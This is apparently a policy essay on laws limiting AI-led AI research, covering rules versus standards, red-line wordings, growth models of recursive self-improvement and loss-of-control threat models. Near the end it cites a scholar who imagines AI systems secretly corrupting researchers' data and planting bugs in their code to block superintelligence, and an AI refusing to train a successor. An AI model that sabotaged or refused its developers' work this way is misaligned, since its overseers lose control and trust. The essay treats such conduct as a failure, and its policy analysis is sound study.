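Mistakes have to be weighed by the harm they do as well as by their frequency, as Schauer weighed them, because some are much worse than others. Suppose a rule gets 200 of 1,000 proposed training runs wrong, all by forbidding harmless ones. Case-by-case review gets only ten wrong, refusing nine harmless runs and permitting one dangerous one. The rule makes twenty times as many mistakes, but it is still better if permitting the dangerous run is worse than refusing 191 harmless ones. If the dangerous run could end in the loss of human control, permitting it is far worse.

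This is the best theoretical argument for a ban, and it rests on two assumptions that opponents can attack. The first is that the rule stops every dangerous run. If a gap in the rule lets one through, as case-by-case review does, the result is the same disaster with 191 more wasted refusals. The second is that refusals do little harm. If some of the refused runs would have taught people how to control later systems, forbidding them could contribute to the disaster the rule is meant to prevent.

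Schauer didn't think rules are always good. He had some sympathy for the view that people overestimate how often officials err and so overvalue rules that tie the government's hands. He thought that who should have the power to depart from a rule depends on the country, the period and the institution. He also noted that rules do little where one party both makes and applies them. A company that can rewrite its own limit when that limit becomes inconvenient is close to that case.

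He also observed that narrowing the rule to admit the guide dog usually seems a smaller assertion of power than widening it to cover bears. If the same holds for AI, officials will find it easier to excuse harmless acts under a broad ban than to extend a narrow one to cover a dangerous act that nobody foresaw. That favours starting with a broad ban and adding exemptions, although whoever grants the exemptions then has the discretion that the ban was meant to remove.

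Even a flat ban might be less rigid in practice than on paper. American law, as Schauer described it, tends to give rules presumptive force: officials apply a rule unless there is an obvious and strong reason not to. If a widely used model had a dangerous flaw that only another model could fix the same day, a prosecutor would probably not charge the engineers for using one. But the same flexibility would tempt companies to describe ordinary deadlines as emergencies.

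### Rare disasters, new methods and less informed officials

Under a standard, a court normally decides what was reasonable only after a company has acted. The company pays damages if it fell short, and other companies learn from the judgment. This doesn't work for a harm that happens once and can't be undone, because there would be no earlier cases to learn from and possibly nobody able to sue afterwards.

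The severity of the harm is a reason to settle each case before the training run starts, which either a fixed ban or a licence would do. An agency could apply a standard before granting a licence, as officials do when they decide whether a new drug is safe enough to sell. A fixed rule doesn't help much if enforcement begins after the catastrophe. Severity favours the ban over the licence only for someone who also distrusts the people who would issue the licence.

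Rapid changes in technique are a reason to prefer a standard to a fixed rule. A standard such as "unreasonably dangerous" still applies when someone invents a new way to train models, whereas a threshold of 10^25 operations covers less each year as algorithms improve. A rule that names a technique may be out of date within months, but a rule about who starts a training run, or how long a company must wait before the next one, should last longer because it doesn't depend on how the training works.

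Regulators also know less than the companies they regulate about what a model can do, what precautions would cost, and which test results look bad. Under a standard, this puts them at a disadvantage in every case. OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 calls for "adaptive" institutions that update their own standards. Khan takes "adaptive" to mean "discretionary" and warns that such a body is always open to influence from the most technically capable party before it. She still thinks adaptive institutions are the right goal, and would protect them with public consultation and published reasons for every change. But those protections would slow decisions down, and speed is one reason to allow discretion.

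Officials who regulate by fixed rules need expertise mainly when they write the rules. Schauer's example is a police officer who tickets drivers for exceeding 55 miles per hour. She has to measure speeds, but she doesn't have to know which speed is dangerous. If she were told only to "ensure safe driving", she would have to know much more. A regulator who knows less than the companies is therefore better off with rules about things an outsider can count, such as operations, days or signatures.

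Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement yet. Until there is, a duty to monitor it can't bind anyone. The lack of a measure weakens both case-by-case judgement and fixed rules. An agency can't judge progress towards recursive self-improvement well, and a rule that simply forbids "recursive self-improvement" is in effect a standard, because whoever applies it has to decide what counts.

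The law must also specify what happens when officials haven't reached a decision. Under the OpenAI blueprint, a federal body would have to evaluate models before release, but it couldn't block them, and a company could release its model if the evaluation missed its deadline. Khan concludes that the requirement would bind companies only to the extent that the evaluator had enough staff to keep up. If training were banned until approved, delays at an overworked agency would hold up the training run. When officials understand a danger poorly, this default may matter more than the choice between a rule and a standard.

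### Five activities under two wordings

Judging how much a ban forbids or misses requires knowing its purpose, which here is to keep people able to examine each generation of AI, and to stop the process, before the next generation begins. The table applies two wordings to five things that the company in the example might do. The first is the red line from the IDAIS Beijing statement, which requires human approval and assistance. The second is ControlAI's condition "No AIs improving AIs", applied to found systems such as language models.

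ControlAI's explanation narrows its condition somewhat, prohibiting AI systems only from having a "major role" in research or development that improves AI. Trivial functions and correcting typing errors don't count as a major role, but a language model training itself by optimising its own parameters does.

| Activity | Threat to human control | IDAIS wording | "Found systems" wording |
|---|---|---|---|
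| The model completes lines of code in a training script | Very small | Allows it | Forbids it if read literally; probably allows it as a minor role |
| The successor trains on data the model wrote | Moderate if nobody checks the data | Allows it | Probably forbids it |
| An agent tunes the training settings | Small for one search, larger if searches follow one another unsupervised | Unclear, because it sets no minimum of assistance | Probably forbids it |
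| An agent designs and launches a large run after a person clicks "approve" | Large | Forbids it, unless token help counts as assistance | Forbids it |
| An agent does alignment research | Varies, and the work may reduce the danger | Allows a report; a repair to itself needs approval and assistance | Allows a report; may forbid a repair |

With code completion, an engineer types half a line, the model suggests the rest, and she reads and accepts it. She has approved the suggestion and done most of the work herself, so the IDAIS wording correctly allows it. Under the other wording, the result depends on what counts as a major role. Completing a single line is surely minor. But many programmers now let the model draft a whole function and then edit it. They could have written the function themselves, only more slowly, and the phrase "major role" doesn't specify how much time the model must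 save before its role becomes major.

With model-written data, the IDAIS wording has the opposite weakness and allows too much. Suppose the company has its model write a million worked mathematics problems, and engineers train the successor on them. The IDAIS condition is met because people approved the plan and ran the training. But nobody has read all the problems, so a flaw in the model could pass to its successor unnoticed. The found-systems wording probably covers this practice, because the data shapes everything the successor learns. It also covers harmless versions, since the definition has no minimum size or ability. For example, a shop that used a language model to label complaints, then trained a small program on the labels to sort them, would have used one found system to make another.

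In the third activity, an agent runs 200 short trials overnight to find the best learning rate, which sets how far the model's weights move at each step of training. The engineer chose the task and supplied the computers, but it is unclear whether this makes the agent's work assistance. The found-systems wording would prohibit the agent's search but allow the ordinary, hand-written programs that engineers have long used for such searches, even if they picked exactly the same setting. One could defend the distinction, because a hand-written search program can't decide to do something else. But some of these programs choose the next trial by fitting a small statistical model to the results so far. That model's parameters come from optimisation, so it is arguably a found system too.

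The fourth activity is the most important one for both wordings to prevent. An agent designs the successor, prepares the training run and asks for permission. A manager clicks "approve", and the agent does the rest. The found-systems wording plainly forbids this. The IDAIS wording forbids it only because it requires human "assistance", and token help might meet that requirement.

Alignment research is the hardest case. Neither wording stops an agent from reporting a flaw in the company's model, but repairing the flaw may count as an improvement. An exemption for alignment research could permit such repairs, but it would need a test for which work qualifies. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better research agent, so a company could truthfully describe much capability research as safety work. A fixed list of exempt tasks would be harder to abuse,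 but it would exclude any alignment work that researchers thought of later.

The IDAIS wording mostly errs by permitting too much, and the found-systems wording by forbidding too much. If a missed danger is far worse than a needless refusal, it is better to forbid too much. But code completion and model-written data are everyday practices, so there would be very many needless refusals. Both texts seem to have been written with revision in mind. IDAIS described its red lines as a non-exhaustive list to build on at later meetings, and the announcement of *A Narrow Path* conceded that no one has a full solution.

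### The dispute over "found systems"

When ControlAI's plan appeared in October 2024, an early critic welcomed the attempt but objected to this condition. He expected the line between major and minor roles to end up either far too restrictive to implement or far too weak to be useful. AI companies exist to do research, he argued, so they would fight a strict version as hard as they could and do everything a lenient one allowed. He also doubted that the condition added much safety. It guards against an accidental runaway process, which he considered a controversial threat, and against malicious developers who use AI to move faster, whom he thought other measures would stop more effectively. He preferred a less demanding plan based on testing whether people can keep control of a system even if it works against them.

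ControlAI replied that the definition had already removed much of the burden. The measure applies only to found systems, so it covers a very small share of all AI activity and leaves most harmless software alone. The critic answered that the definition still covers ChatGPT and nearly every other AI system that people consider useful today, so the condition remained onerous.

Both claims about scope are plausible because they concern different software. The definition excludes hand-written software, which is most of the world's software, but it covers almost every AI tool that speeds up research at a frontier developer, because those tools are found systems. ControlAI could reasonably say that frontier developers are the intended target. But the definition only settles which software the condition covers. A better definition wouldn't answer the critic's main complaint, which was about how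 large a role that software may play.

Giftson T reached a similar view of the plan's drafting in *Red Teaming A Narrow Path* (2025), an entry in a policy contest on ControlAI's proposals. He looked for weaknesses in all six of the plan's policies and had to start by correcting vague definitions. He also found the policies on AI capabilities technically unsound. A single contest entry is weak evidence, but an outsider can spot vague definitions fairly easily, and the five activities above support the same conclusion.

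The critic's dilemma may also be less severe than he thought. Almost every legal line is unclear in some cases, and companies test the limits of most of them. A legislature could replace "major role" with a list under which models may complete code and answer questions but may not launch training runs or choose what their successors learn from. The list would contain mistakes and need updating, but a company could read it and know what was allowed.

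### When approval becomes a formality

A ban that allows self-improvement with human approval has a different weakness, which is that the approver may start approving changes without properly reviewing them. The requirement would then hardly slow the process, least of all at the most aggressive companies.

Conitzer's comparison with judges who defer to risk scores gave a psychological reason to expect this, and the approver's workload gives another. Suppose the company's agents submit 40 plans a week, and a competent person needs a full working day to examine one properly. If one approver examines each plan properly, she can finish five a week. The other seven-eighths wait, and the company loses most of the speed it wanted from the agents. If she skims, every plan goes through on time. The company could hire seven more approvers to keep up, but it would need still more once the agents got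 faster.

One suggested remedy is to measure how autonomous a company's research has become and to draw the line at "only somewhat autonomous". Anthropic's index attempts this for one company, but it relies partly on AI systems' ratings, and no outside body has adopted it as a common measure. Even a good threshold might only delay superintelligence, since people and AI working together could still reach it.

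Another suggestion is to set the limit by a system's ability rather than by research method. The test could be how well an agent runs a small business or manages a long software project. Such a rule would not depend on the approver's diligence. However, it needs trustworthy tests, and a system might improve quickly between them. Supporters of a red line on self-improvement also want the law to apply well before superintelligence. An ability threshold low enough to do that would forbid many useful models that have never helped to build another.

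A more modest remedy is to write the conditions of a real review into the law. The approver would have to work for someone other than the company. She would have at least ten working days to review each plan, receive a summary that the agent hadn't written, and rerun a sample of the agent's experiments. A determined company could still find a compliant approver, and the approver might understand little of what she read. But an inspector can check whether she had ten days and reran the experiments, which is much easier than checking whether her oversight was "meaningful".

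### Why prison terms need precise words

Several of the American proposals would send people to prison, and courts demand more precision from criminal laws than from most others. The Constitution's guarantee of due process requires a criminal law to give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids, and the law must not leave police and prosecutors free to make up its meaning. In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that punished state contractors for paying less than the "current rate" of wages in the locality, because it was unclear which rate that was or where the locality ended.

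"Meaningful human oversight" and a "major role" seem at least as hard to define. An engineer at the company who lets an agent tune the settings overnight can't look up whether she has committed a crime. If she is cautious, she will give up code completion and alignment research too, making the ban much broader in practice than intended. A bolder colleague will carry on, knowing that courts tend to resolve serious doubts about a criminal law's meaning in the defendant's favour.

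Criminal law can still use standards. Reckless driving is a crime almost everywhere, and drivers have a shared sense of what recklessness looks like. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the Supreme Court upheld criminal penalties under the antitrust laws even though the offence depended on whether a restraint of trade was unreasonable, but businesses had the older law on restraint of trade to guide them. AI engineers have no comparable body of experience with self-improvement, and even Conitzer's working group couldn't agree on what the term covers.

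Regulators may take a long time to supply the definitions. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring companies to report cyber incidents, and Khan notes that four years later there was still no settled definition of which incidents it covers. She also complains that OpenAI's blueprint never defines "severe risk", though several of its duties depend on the term.

Lawmakers should probably reserve prison for a few acts that anyone can recognise, such as launching an unregistered training run above a stated size or switching off required logging. Fines or the loss of a licence could cover vaguer cases, since a regulator's mistake would then do less damage to an individual. Khanna's proposed penalties for disabling safeguards partly follow this pattern.

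### Rules that aren't bans

How early lawmakers settle the content of a law and how much the law forbids are separate choices, but arguments for a rule are often mistaken for arguments for a ban. A speed limit, for example, is a rule that still allows people to drive. Bengio's proposal is a ban, but the word "meaningful" makes it work largely as a standard.

A fixed waiting period is also a rule, and it would offer much of the protection against bad judgement that makes a ban attractive. Suppose the law required a company to wait 90 days after finishing a model before using it to help train another. Nobody would have to decide whether the model was dangerous or whether its role in the training was major, and a manager eager to continue on day 60 couldn't argue that this model was a special case.

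The three-month wait would also remain fairly effective if techniques changed. If each generation depended on the one before, there could be at most about four a year, even if AI systems could design and train a successor in an afternoon. At today's pace, the burden would be modest. A company that needs six months to train a model would need nine months per generation, and it could use older models for research in the meantime.

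A waiting period limits the number of steps in a year but not the size of each one, so a single large advance could still take the company past the point where people can stop the process. It also doesn't ensure that anyone examines the model during the 90 days. And the law would still need to define a new model, because a company that updated the same model slightly every night could claim that it had never finished a new one.

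## Growth models and the argument for acting before acceleration is visible

Lawmakers have to decide when to limit AI-led research as well as how. They could forbid AI systems from building their successors now, or they could monitor progress and step in if it starts to run away. Waiting would preserve the benefits of this research until there is a reason to give them up. The case for acting now is that evidence of runaway progress may come too late for lawmakers to stop it.

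Supporters of a prohibition argue that AI systems that help build better AI systems might make progress accelerate. At first the acceleration would look much like ordinary progress, and the data would show it clearly only once it was well under way. Legislatures take months or years to write and pass a law, and agencies need more time to enforce it. If lawmakers wait until they observe acceleration before imposing a limit, it might take effect too late for anyone to stop or reverse the process.

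Scher and colleagues use this reasoning to argue for halting AI development before any system can automate AI research, because they think such systems might produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. They also expect an agreement to become harder to police the longer countries delay, as powerful chips spread and more places learn to make them. According to CSET, some observers doubt the first step of the argument and see AI's growing role in research as just the adoption of another software tool.

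### A model of growth that feeds on itself

A simple equation makes the disagreement precise. If A is AI ability and t is time, suppose that

dA/dt = g A^(1+d).

Here g sets the initial speed of growth, and d determines how the doubling time changes. When d is zero, ability doubles at regular intervals. When d is negative, each doubling takes longer than the last, and when d is positive, each takes less time.

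Suppose that ability is growing at a pace that would double it in four months, and that d is 0.3. The first doubling takes about 3.6 months because the pace picks up along the way. The next three take 2.9, 2.4 and 1.9 months, each about 81% as long as the one before. Because the intervals keep shrinking at this rate, even infinitely many doublings would take a finite total time. The formula reaches infinity after T/(d ln 2), where T is the doubling time at the initial pace and ln 2 is about 0.69. For these inputs, that is about 19 months.

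Genewein and colleagues call this hyperbolic growth, and they expect frictions to slow it long before it reaches infinity. The inputs are also only illustrative. With d at 0.1, the formula diverges after almost five years. The model is useful mainly for showing what the warning signs would look like.

| Months from the start | Ability if d = 0 | Ability if d = 0.3 | Pace if d = 0.3, compared with the start |
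|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 times | 1.8 times | 1.2 times |
| 6 | 2.8 times | 3.5 times | 1.5 times |
| 9.6 | 5.3 times | 10 times | 2 times |
| 14.4 | 12 times | 100 times | 4 times |

After three months, the accelerating system is about a week ahead of the steady one. After six months, it is about five weeks ahead, a gap that noisy benchmarks could easily hide. By the time the pace has doubled, half of the 19 months have gone.

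METR estimated that the pace at Anthropic had risen by a factor of 1.9, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, which indicates how hard the pace is to measure. An official with the same evidence couldn't tell whether the company was in the first row of the table or the third. Nor could anyone use the 1.9 in the formula to calculate a date, because the rise might have been a single jump, and d describes whether the pace keeps rising as ability rises.

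The point of no return would come before the formula diverges, though nobody knows at what level of ability. If it came at ten times the initial ability, lawmakers in the example would have no time left once the pace had doubled. They would have less than five months if it came at 100 times, and about ten weeks more than that if it came at 1,000 times.

Steady growth would also reach 100 times the initial ability, after about 27 months, without ever setting off an alarm that responds only to acceleration. Acceleration shortens the time people have to react, but the danger comes from what the systems can do. Anyone who thinks AI becomes uncontrollable at some level of ability therefore has reason to worry about steady growth too.

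How much time lawmakers need is also uncertain. The cyber-incident law of 2022 still lacked a key definition four years later, but Congress passed the Patriot Act within 45 days of the attacks of September 11, 2001. In the model, a legislature that needs two years from the moment the pace doubles will be in time only if d is below about 0.12, while one that needs three months will be in time for any d up to almost 1. Congress is unlikely to act as quickly on a disputed estimate of the pace of AI research as it did after attacks that everyone had seen.

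### Does the loop sustain itself yet?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, most of them economists, made the best recent attempt to estimate whether d is above zero. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), they asked when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration.

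Their models track algorithmic efficiency, or how little computation developers need to train an AI system of a given ability. Economists use the term elasticity for the percentage by which the rate of new improvements rises when efficiency rises by 1%, here counting every way efficiency affects that rate. In the simple growth equation, this elasticity equals 1 + d, so acceleration sustains itself when the elasticity is above 1, meaning d is above zero.

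Earlier discoveries affect how hard the next ones are to find. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the elasticity from this effect alone is well below 1, because ideas get harder to find and companies need ever more researchers to sustain the same growth. AI adds a second effect, since better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps to find better algorithms. For progress to accelerate, the combined elasticity from the two effects has to exceed 1. Good omitted this condition when he wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

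Cunningham and colleagues then roughly quantify the loop. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both tripled each year, which suggests that doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must in turn roughly double research effort, so each point must raise it by about 15%.

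They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point, based on a fourfold productivity increase that they consider very likely too high. Engineers at Anthropic reported that increase from using Claude. Studies had found no clear gain in engineers' productivity in early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model. A 9% gain per point, compounded over 16 points, gives roughly the factor of four. On these numbers, d is below zero, and the loop would fade if people stopped adding researchers and chips.

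The margin is small, however. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold. With that figure and the others unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, below the estimated gain of 9%. The answers of staff who told METR that AI made them 12 times as productive would imply a gain of about 17% per point over the same 16 points, which is above even the original threshold. That poll was very weak evidence, and the newest model is probably more than 16 points ahead, which would lower the figure. Still, the conclusion that the gain per point has not yet passed the threshold depends heavily on which rough estimate one uses, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain is rising.

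Some of the feedback also lies outside AI research. More capable models earn more money, which buys more chips, which train more capable models. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop could in principle sustain an acceleration with no contribution from AI researchers, though they expect that acceleration to be slower. A ban on AI improving AI wouldn't affect this loop, but the computing limits in the draft treaty and the Sanders-Casar act would.

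### Bottlenecks

Even if d rises above zero, it may not stay there. Research could run short of human judgement, computing power for experiments, or good data. Some improvements also have a limit. If the low-level code that runs a model uses half of a chip's capacity, improving that code can at most double its efficiency. AI may therefore produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt, in which progress surges while AI works through the problems it is good at, then slows because of the problems it isn't good at.

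Better algorithms may also need bigger training runs to be of any use. Recent research suggests that most algorithmic progress has helped large models more than small ones. In the extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues work through, AI ability stops rising once training computation stops growing, however good the algorithms become. That would strengthen the case for waiting, because new data centres take years to build and a government could see them being built.

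Another limit is how many researchers can usefully work at once. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for Epoch AI, Trammell (2026) gives the example of engineers trying to make a robot factory more productive. However many engineers join the team, they won't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, and some of these steps have to wait for others. Two teams that make the same discovery also achieve no more than one team would. The usual growth models ignore this limit and assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion.

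Trammell concludes that the outcome depends on how quickly people and AI systems get better at dividing up research and combining the results. If this skill improves as fast as the effective number of researchers, the usual models hold. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than the technology itself, growth still explodes, but later. If it improves just fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation speeds up progress but doesn't make it accelerate forever. In the growth equation, these three cases correspond roughly to an unchanged d, a smaller d, and a d of zero with a larger g.

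AI systems doing research have advantages here, since new copies start with everything the others know and can share code and results immediately. But they are also likely to have the same blind spots. Trammell thinks automated research will probably still produce an explosion, but says hardly anyone has studied how strong this limit is.

Bottlenecks weaken the case for acting early only if they slow AI progress before people lose control. A bottleneck that ends the acceleration at 1,000 times today's ability would come too late if people lose control at 100 times. Cunningham and colleagues think the first acceleration is likely to be narrow, confined to tasks such as coding and mathematics where a computer can check the answer. Lawmakers watching employment or economic growth would see very little sign of it. But a narrow system might also be less able to escape human control, which would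 make it less dangerous.

### Feedback that starts before the acceleration shows

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) gives some mathematical support to the claim that the warning comes late. Burtsev, of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, defines a reproduction number for AI research, similar to the one epidemiologists use for infections. It is the gain in research productivity from a small improvement in AI, multiplied by the share of that gain that survives testing and reaches the next system, and divided by how much harder the improvement makes further progress. If an improvement would raise productivity by 6%, half of the gain survives, and further progress becomes 2% harder, the number is 0.06 × 0.5 / 0.02, or 1.5.

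When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle. In Burtsev's basic model, the number doesn't depend on how fast research is going, so a company that spends heavily but has a number below 1 may progress faster than a company already above 1. When the number first passes 1, the extra growth starts from almost nothing, so it is hard to distinguish from ordinary progress.

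Burtsev ran the model for several strengths of feedback, starting from a baseline in which human-level AI arrives in 2050.

| Strength of feedback | Years until human-level AI | Further years until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 (the number stays below 1) | 21 | 53 |
| 3 (slightly above 1 for a time) | 13 | 12 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev chose the values to show different kinds of behaviour, and nobody has measured the strength of the feedback, so these are not forecasts. But the pattern matters for anyone planning to react in time, because stronger feedback shortens the second stage far more than the first. If human-level AI arrives modestly earlier than expected, what follows could happen drastically faster than expected.

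The results also count against an alarmist reading, because passing a reproduction number of 1 is not irreversible. At a strength of 3, the number rises slightly above 1 but falls back well before AI reaches human level, as research gets harder. A compulsory wait between models would also slow growth, even while the number remained above 1. When research is very fast and the number is 2, gains can double at most once per development cycle, and the wait would lengthen each cycle.

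Burtsev ends by suggesting that, if self-improvement takes hold, changes in the feedback may become detectable before the most visible acceleration, which weakens the argument for acting early. An inspector could measure how much each new model speeds up work on the next one, without waiting for benchmark scores to climb, but she would need data that companies don't publish. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for how much computing power companies use to run AI for research, and they list this among the things companies could reasonably disclose. The inspector would also need to examine the whole industry, because in Burtsev's model every company can be below 1 while the industry is above it, if improvements spread easily between them.

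That is a good argument for compulsory reporting, which would make waiting safer. But as long as companies keep the figures to themselves, officials won't have the evidence they would be waiting for.

### When acting early pays

Suppose a government can ban AI-led AI research now or respond later if it has to. Acting now is worthwhile if

p × q × L > C,

where p is the chance of explosive growth without a ban, q is the chance that a later response fails, L is the loss if it does, and C is the value of the benefits that a ban gives up. The formula assumes that the ban works. If it has only an even chance of preventing the disaster, the left side is half as large.

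| p | q | L divided by C | p × q × L, in multiples of C | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 100 | 5 | Act now |
| 10% | 5% | 100 | 0.5 | Wait |
| 1% | 50% | 100 | 0.5 | Wait |
| 10% | 50% | 10 | 0.5 | Wait |
| 1% | 5% | 10,000 | 5 | Act now |

Changing any one of the first row's inputs by a factor of ten reverses the verdict, and none of them is known to within a factor of ten. Forecasts give only a rough guide to p. In an August 2025 study cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective computing power would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predictions) gave an 8% chance. Even that tripled growth rate would fall well short of an explosion. In May 2026 Anthropic's Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of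 2028, but such a system wouldn't by itself make d positive.

The 10% chance of human extinction that Scher and colleagues take from surveys isn't a value for p either, because it already allows for the fact that people may respond in time, and it includes other routes to disaster. If self-improvement accounted for all of that risk, p × q would be 10%, and a ban that worked would be worthwhile whenever the loss was more than ten times the benefits given up.

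Supporters of a ban may say that it is robust to uncertainty about takeoff, since it prevents a disaster if takeoff is fast and merely has some downsides if takeoff is slow. This is partly true. If we keep the other assumptions in the first row, but a later response fails 80% of the time in a fast takeoff and 5% of the time in a slow one, a ban is worthwhile if the chance that an explosion would be fast is more than about 7%. Its supporters therefore don't have to know how fast takeoff will be, only that a fast one isn't very unlikely.

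But C also depends on the speed. If takeoff is slow, a ban that nobody lifts gives up benefits for decades. Doubling C raises the break-even chance from 7% to 20%. So a ban can still be worthwhile despite some uncertainty about speed, if L is much larger than C. People who doubt that losing control of AI would be so catastrophic, or who expect AI to cure diseases soon, will get a different answer from the same formula.

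Legislators could also reduce q without an immediate ban by passing a law now that takes effect automatically when AI progress reaches a stated pace. In the growth example, a trigger at 1.5 times the initial pace would leave almost 13 months, none of which would be spent on parliamentary debate. This is probably the best alternative to an immediate ban. Its weakness is measurement, since a trigger of 1.5 falls inside METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9. A company that exceeded the trigger would have good reason to prefer the method that gave the lower figure.

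### Keeping the option to build later

Economists have a reason to treat irreversible choices differently from others. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how valuable it would be if preserved. People who preserve the area can still develop it later, but development can't be undone. If they expect to learn more in the meantime, preserving it has an extra value that a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out. This holds even for someone who isn't averse to risk.

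The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose going ahead now has a 90% chance of a gain of 110 and a 10% chance of a loss of 800. The expected result is 99 − 80, or +19, which is better than never going ahead. But if researchers could find out within a year whether it was safe, waiting would reduce the gain only from 110 to 100 and would avoid the loss. The expected result of waiting is 0.9 × 100, or +90.

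The advantage comes entirely from what people learn. If they learned nothing during the year, they would face the same gamble with a smaller prize, worth +10, and would have done better to go ahead at once. Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. Alignment researchers would still learn some things during a ban by studying existing models. But if people can learn how to control more capable systems only by building them, a ban delays the knowledge that is supposed to justify ending it.

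A ban can also do irreversible harm, because lifting it doesn't help people who have already died of diseases that AI would have helped to cure. Arrow and Fisher's argument therefore supports a pause with a research programme and a way to lift the restrictions much more strongly than it supports a permanent prohibition. The argument also depends on everyone waiting, because one company's restraint doesn't preserve the option if another goes ahead.

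### Could the same argument ban anything?

If L is large enough, a tiny p will justify a ban on almost anything. In *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein (2005) made a general version of this objection to the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should act against possible harms before they have proof. He argued that there are risks on every side, so a strong version of the principle forbids the precaution along with the thing it is meant to prevent. For example, a ban on AI research might delay a vaccine that would have stopped a pandemic.

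The objection is a good one against anyone who relies on the last row of the table, where p is 1%, q is 5% and the argument depends entirely on the size of the loss. It is weaker when there is independent evidence for p. Before CERN switched on the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, some people feared that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. The loss would have been total, but physicists could point out that cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years without any such effect. Nobody can offer similar reassurance about AI research. There is a plausible mechanism, AI already does part of the research, and the best estimate of the feedback is 9% per point, against a threshold of 15%. This doesn't establish that p is high, but it distinguishes AI from most things one could imagine ending the world.

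Scher and colleagues accept that bans are not usually the best way to deal with dangerous technologies, but argue that superintelligence is an exception. They point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely than 10% and would kill far fewer people. But governments license nuclear power stations, and most don't ban them, so the comparison supports strict regulation more clearly than prohibition.

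### Writing a law before anyone understands the danger

A ban that comes early enough to be safe will be based on poor information. Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), which is that people can't foresee a technology's harms until it has become hard to change. The proposals on AI already show signs of this problem, with a definition that depends on the phrase "major role" and computing thresholds that cover less each year.

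Scher and colleagues reply that governments can revise the thresholds during negotiations or after the agreement takes effect. Since nobody knows how large a training run has to be before it becomes dangerous, they would set the thresholds low at first. That is reasonable if a threshold that is too high does more harm than one that is too low. But starting low makes revision the most important part of the agreement, and under their draft either superpower can block changes.

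An early ban could also prevent people from finding out whether it was needed. To measure the limits on parallel research, Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same task, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and seeing when extra agents stop helping. This would be one of the more useful experiments for estimating d, but ControlAI's condition would forbid it because it involves AI systems improving an AI system. A law could exempt experiments below a certain size, and should do so if it is meant to gain time for learning.

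### Would an AI want to improve itself?

Most discussions of runaway AI assume that a system able to improve itself would do so, since greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib (2024), a law professor at the University of Houston, disputes this assumption in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. He uses "want" as shorthand for how a goal-seeking system would behave, so his argument doesn't require the system to have feelings.

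People fear very capable AI because its goals might conflict with theirs and nobody knows how to prevent that. An AI considering whether to build a more capable AI would face the same problem. Giving its successor the same training objective wouldn't solve it, because systems often learn to pursue something that merely coincided with reward during training. In one experiment, an AI rewarded for opening chests learned to collect keys, and it kept collecting them even when there were twice as many keys as chests. A successor could likewise learn goals that its maker would consider disastrous.

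Salib argues that the outcome depends on the order in which an AI acquires three abilities: recognising this risk, improving itself, and aligning a successor with its own goals. He thinks recognising the risk is the easiest, since most people can follow the argument, while few can improve an AI system and nobody has solved alignment. An AI that could improve itself would therefore already see the danger, and would hold off until it knew how to align a successor. He predicts that progress would level off at roughly human ability, at least if the decision were left to the AI systems.

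Salib also posted a shorter version on the Alignment Forum. Commenters objected that an AI could improve itself more safely by running on faster chips, copying itself and deleting the copies after each task, or changing itself gradually and keeping backups. Salib replied that cautious changes were less likely to transform the AI's abilities, and that a version whose goals had drifted wouldn't want to restore the backup.

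Salib's argument might lower p for a runaway process that no person asked for. It has much less bearing on the process that the proposed bans address, in which a company directs its systems to build better ones. Salib sets aside AI tools that people use to improve AI and that have no model of their own goals, though he calls them a serious danger. Much of today's AI research automation may be closer to that description. The product that Conitzer asked to train a language model did so. If a future system refused, its developer would probably regard the refusal as a fault and train it away.

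An AI that resisted in secret would not be reassuring either. Salib imagines such systems protecting people from superintelligence by corrupting researchers' data and putting bugs in their code, but a company whose models did that would already have lost control of them. He says in the paper that his argument is not a case against careful regulation.

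## Game theory of a race and what a shared ban changes

Many people who build AI fear AI self-improvement but keep working towards it. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development (Fortune, 2026). They didn't ask for a ban or an immediate slowdown. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that going slower would help but "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" (quoted in Business Standard, *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*).

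Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two explanations for why developers race. They may race only because they don't trust each other, in which case a public promise could end the race. But if they would race even with complete trust, a promise could not end it.

### Two payoff tables

Conitzer models a game in which two players, who could be companies or countries, each decide once whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player who starts gets a benefit but also causes expected damage that both players suffer equally.

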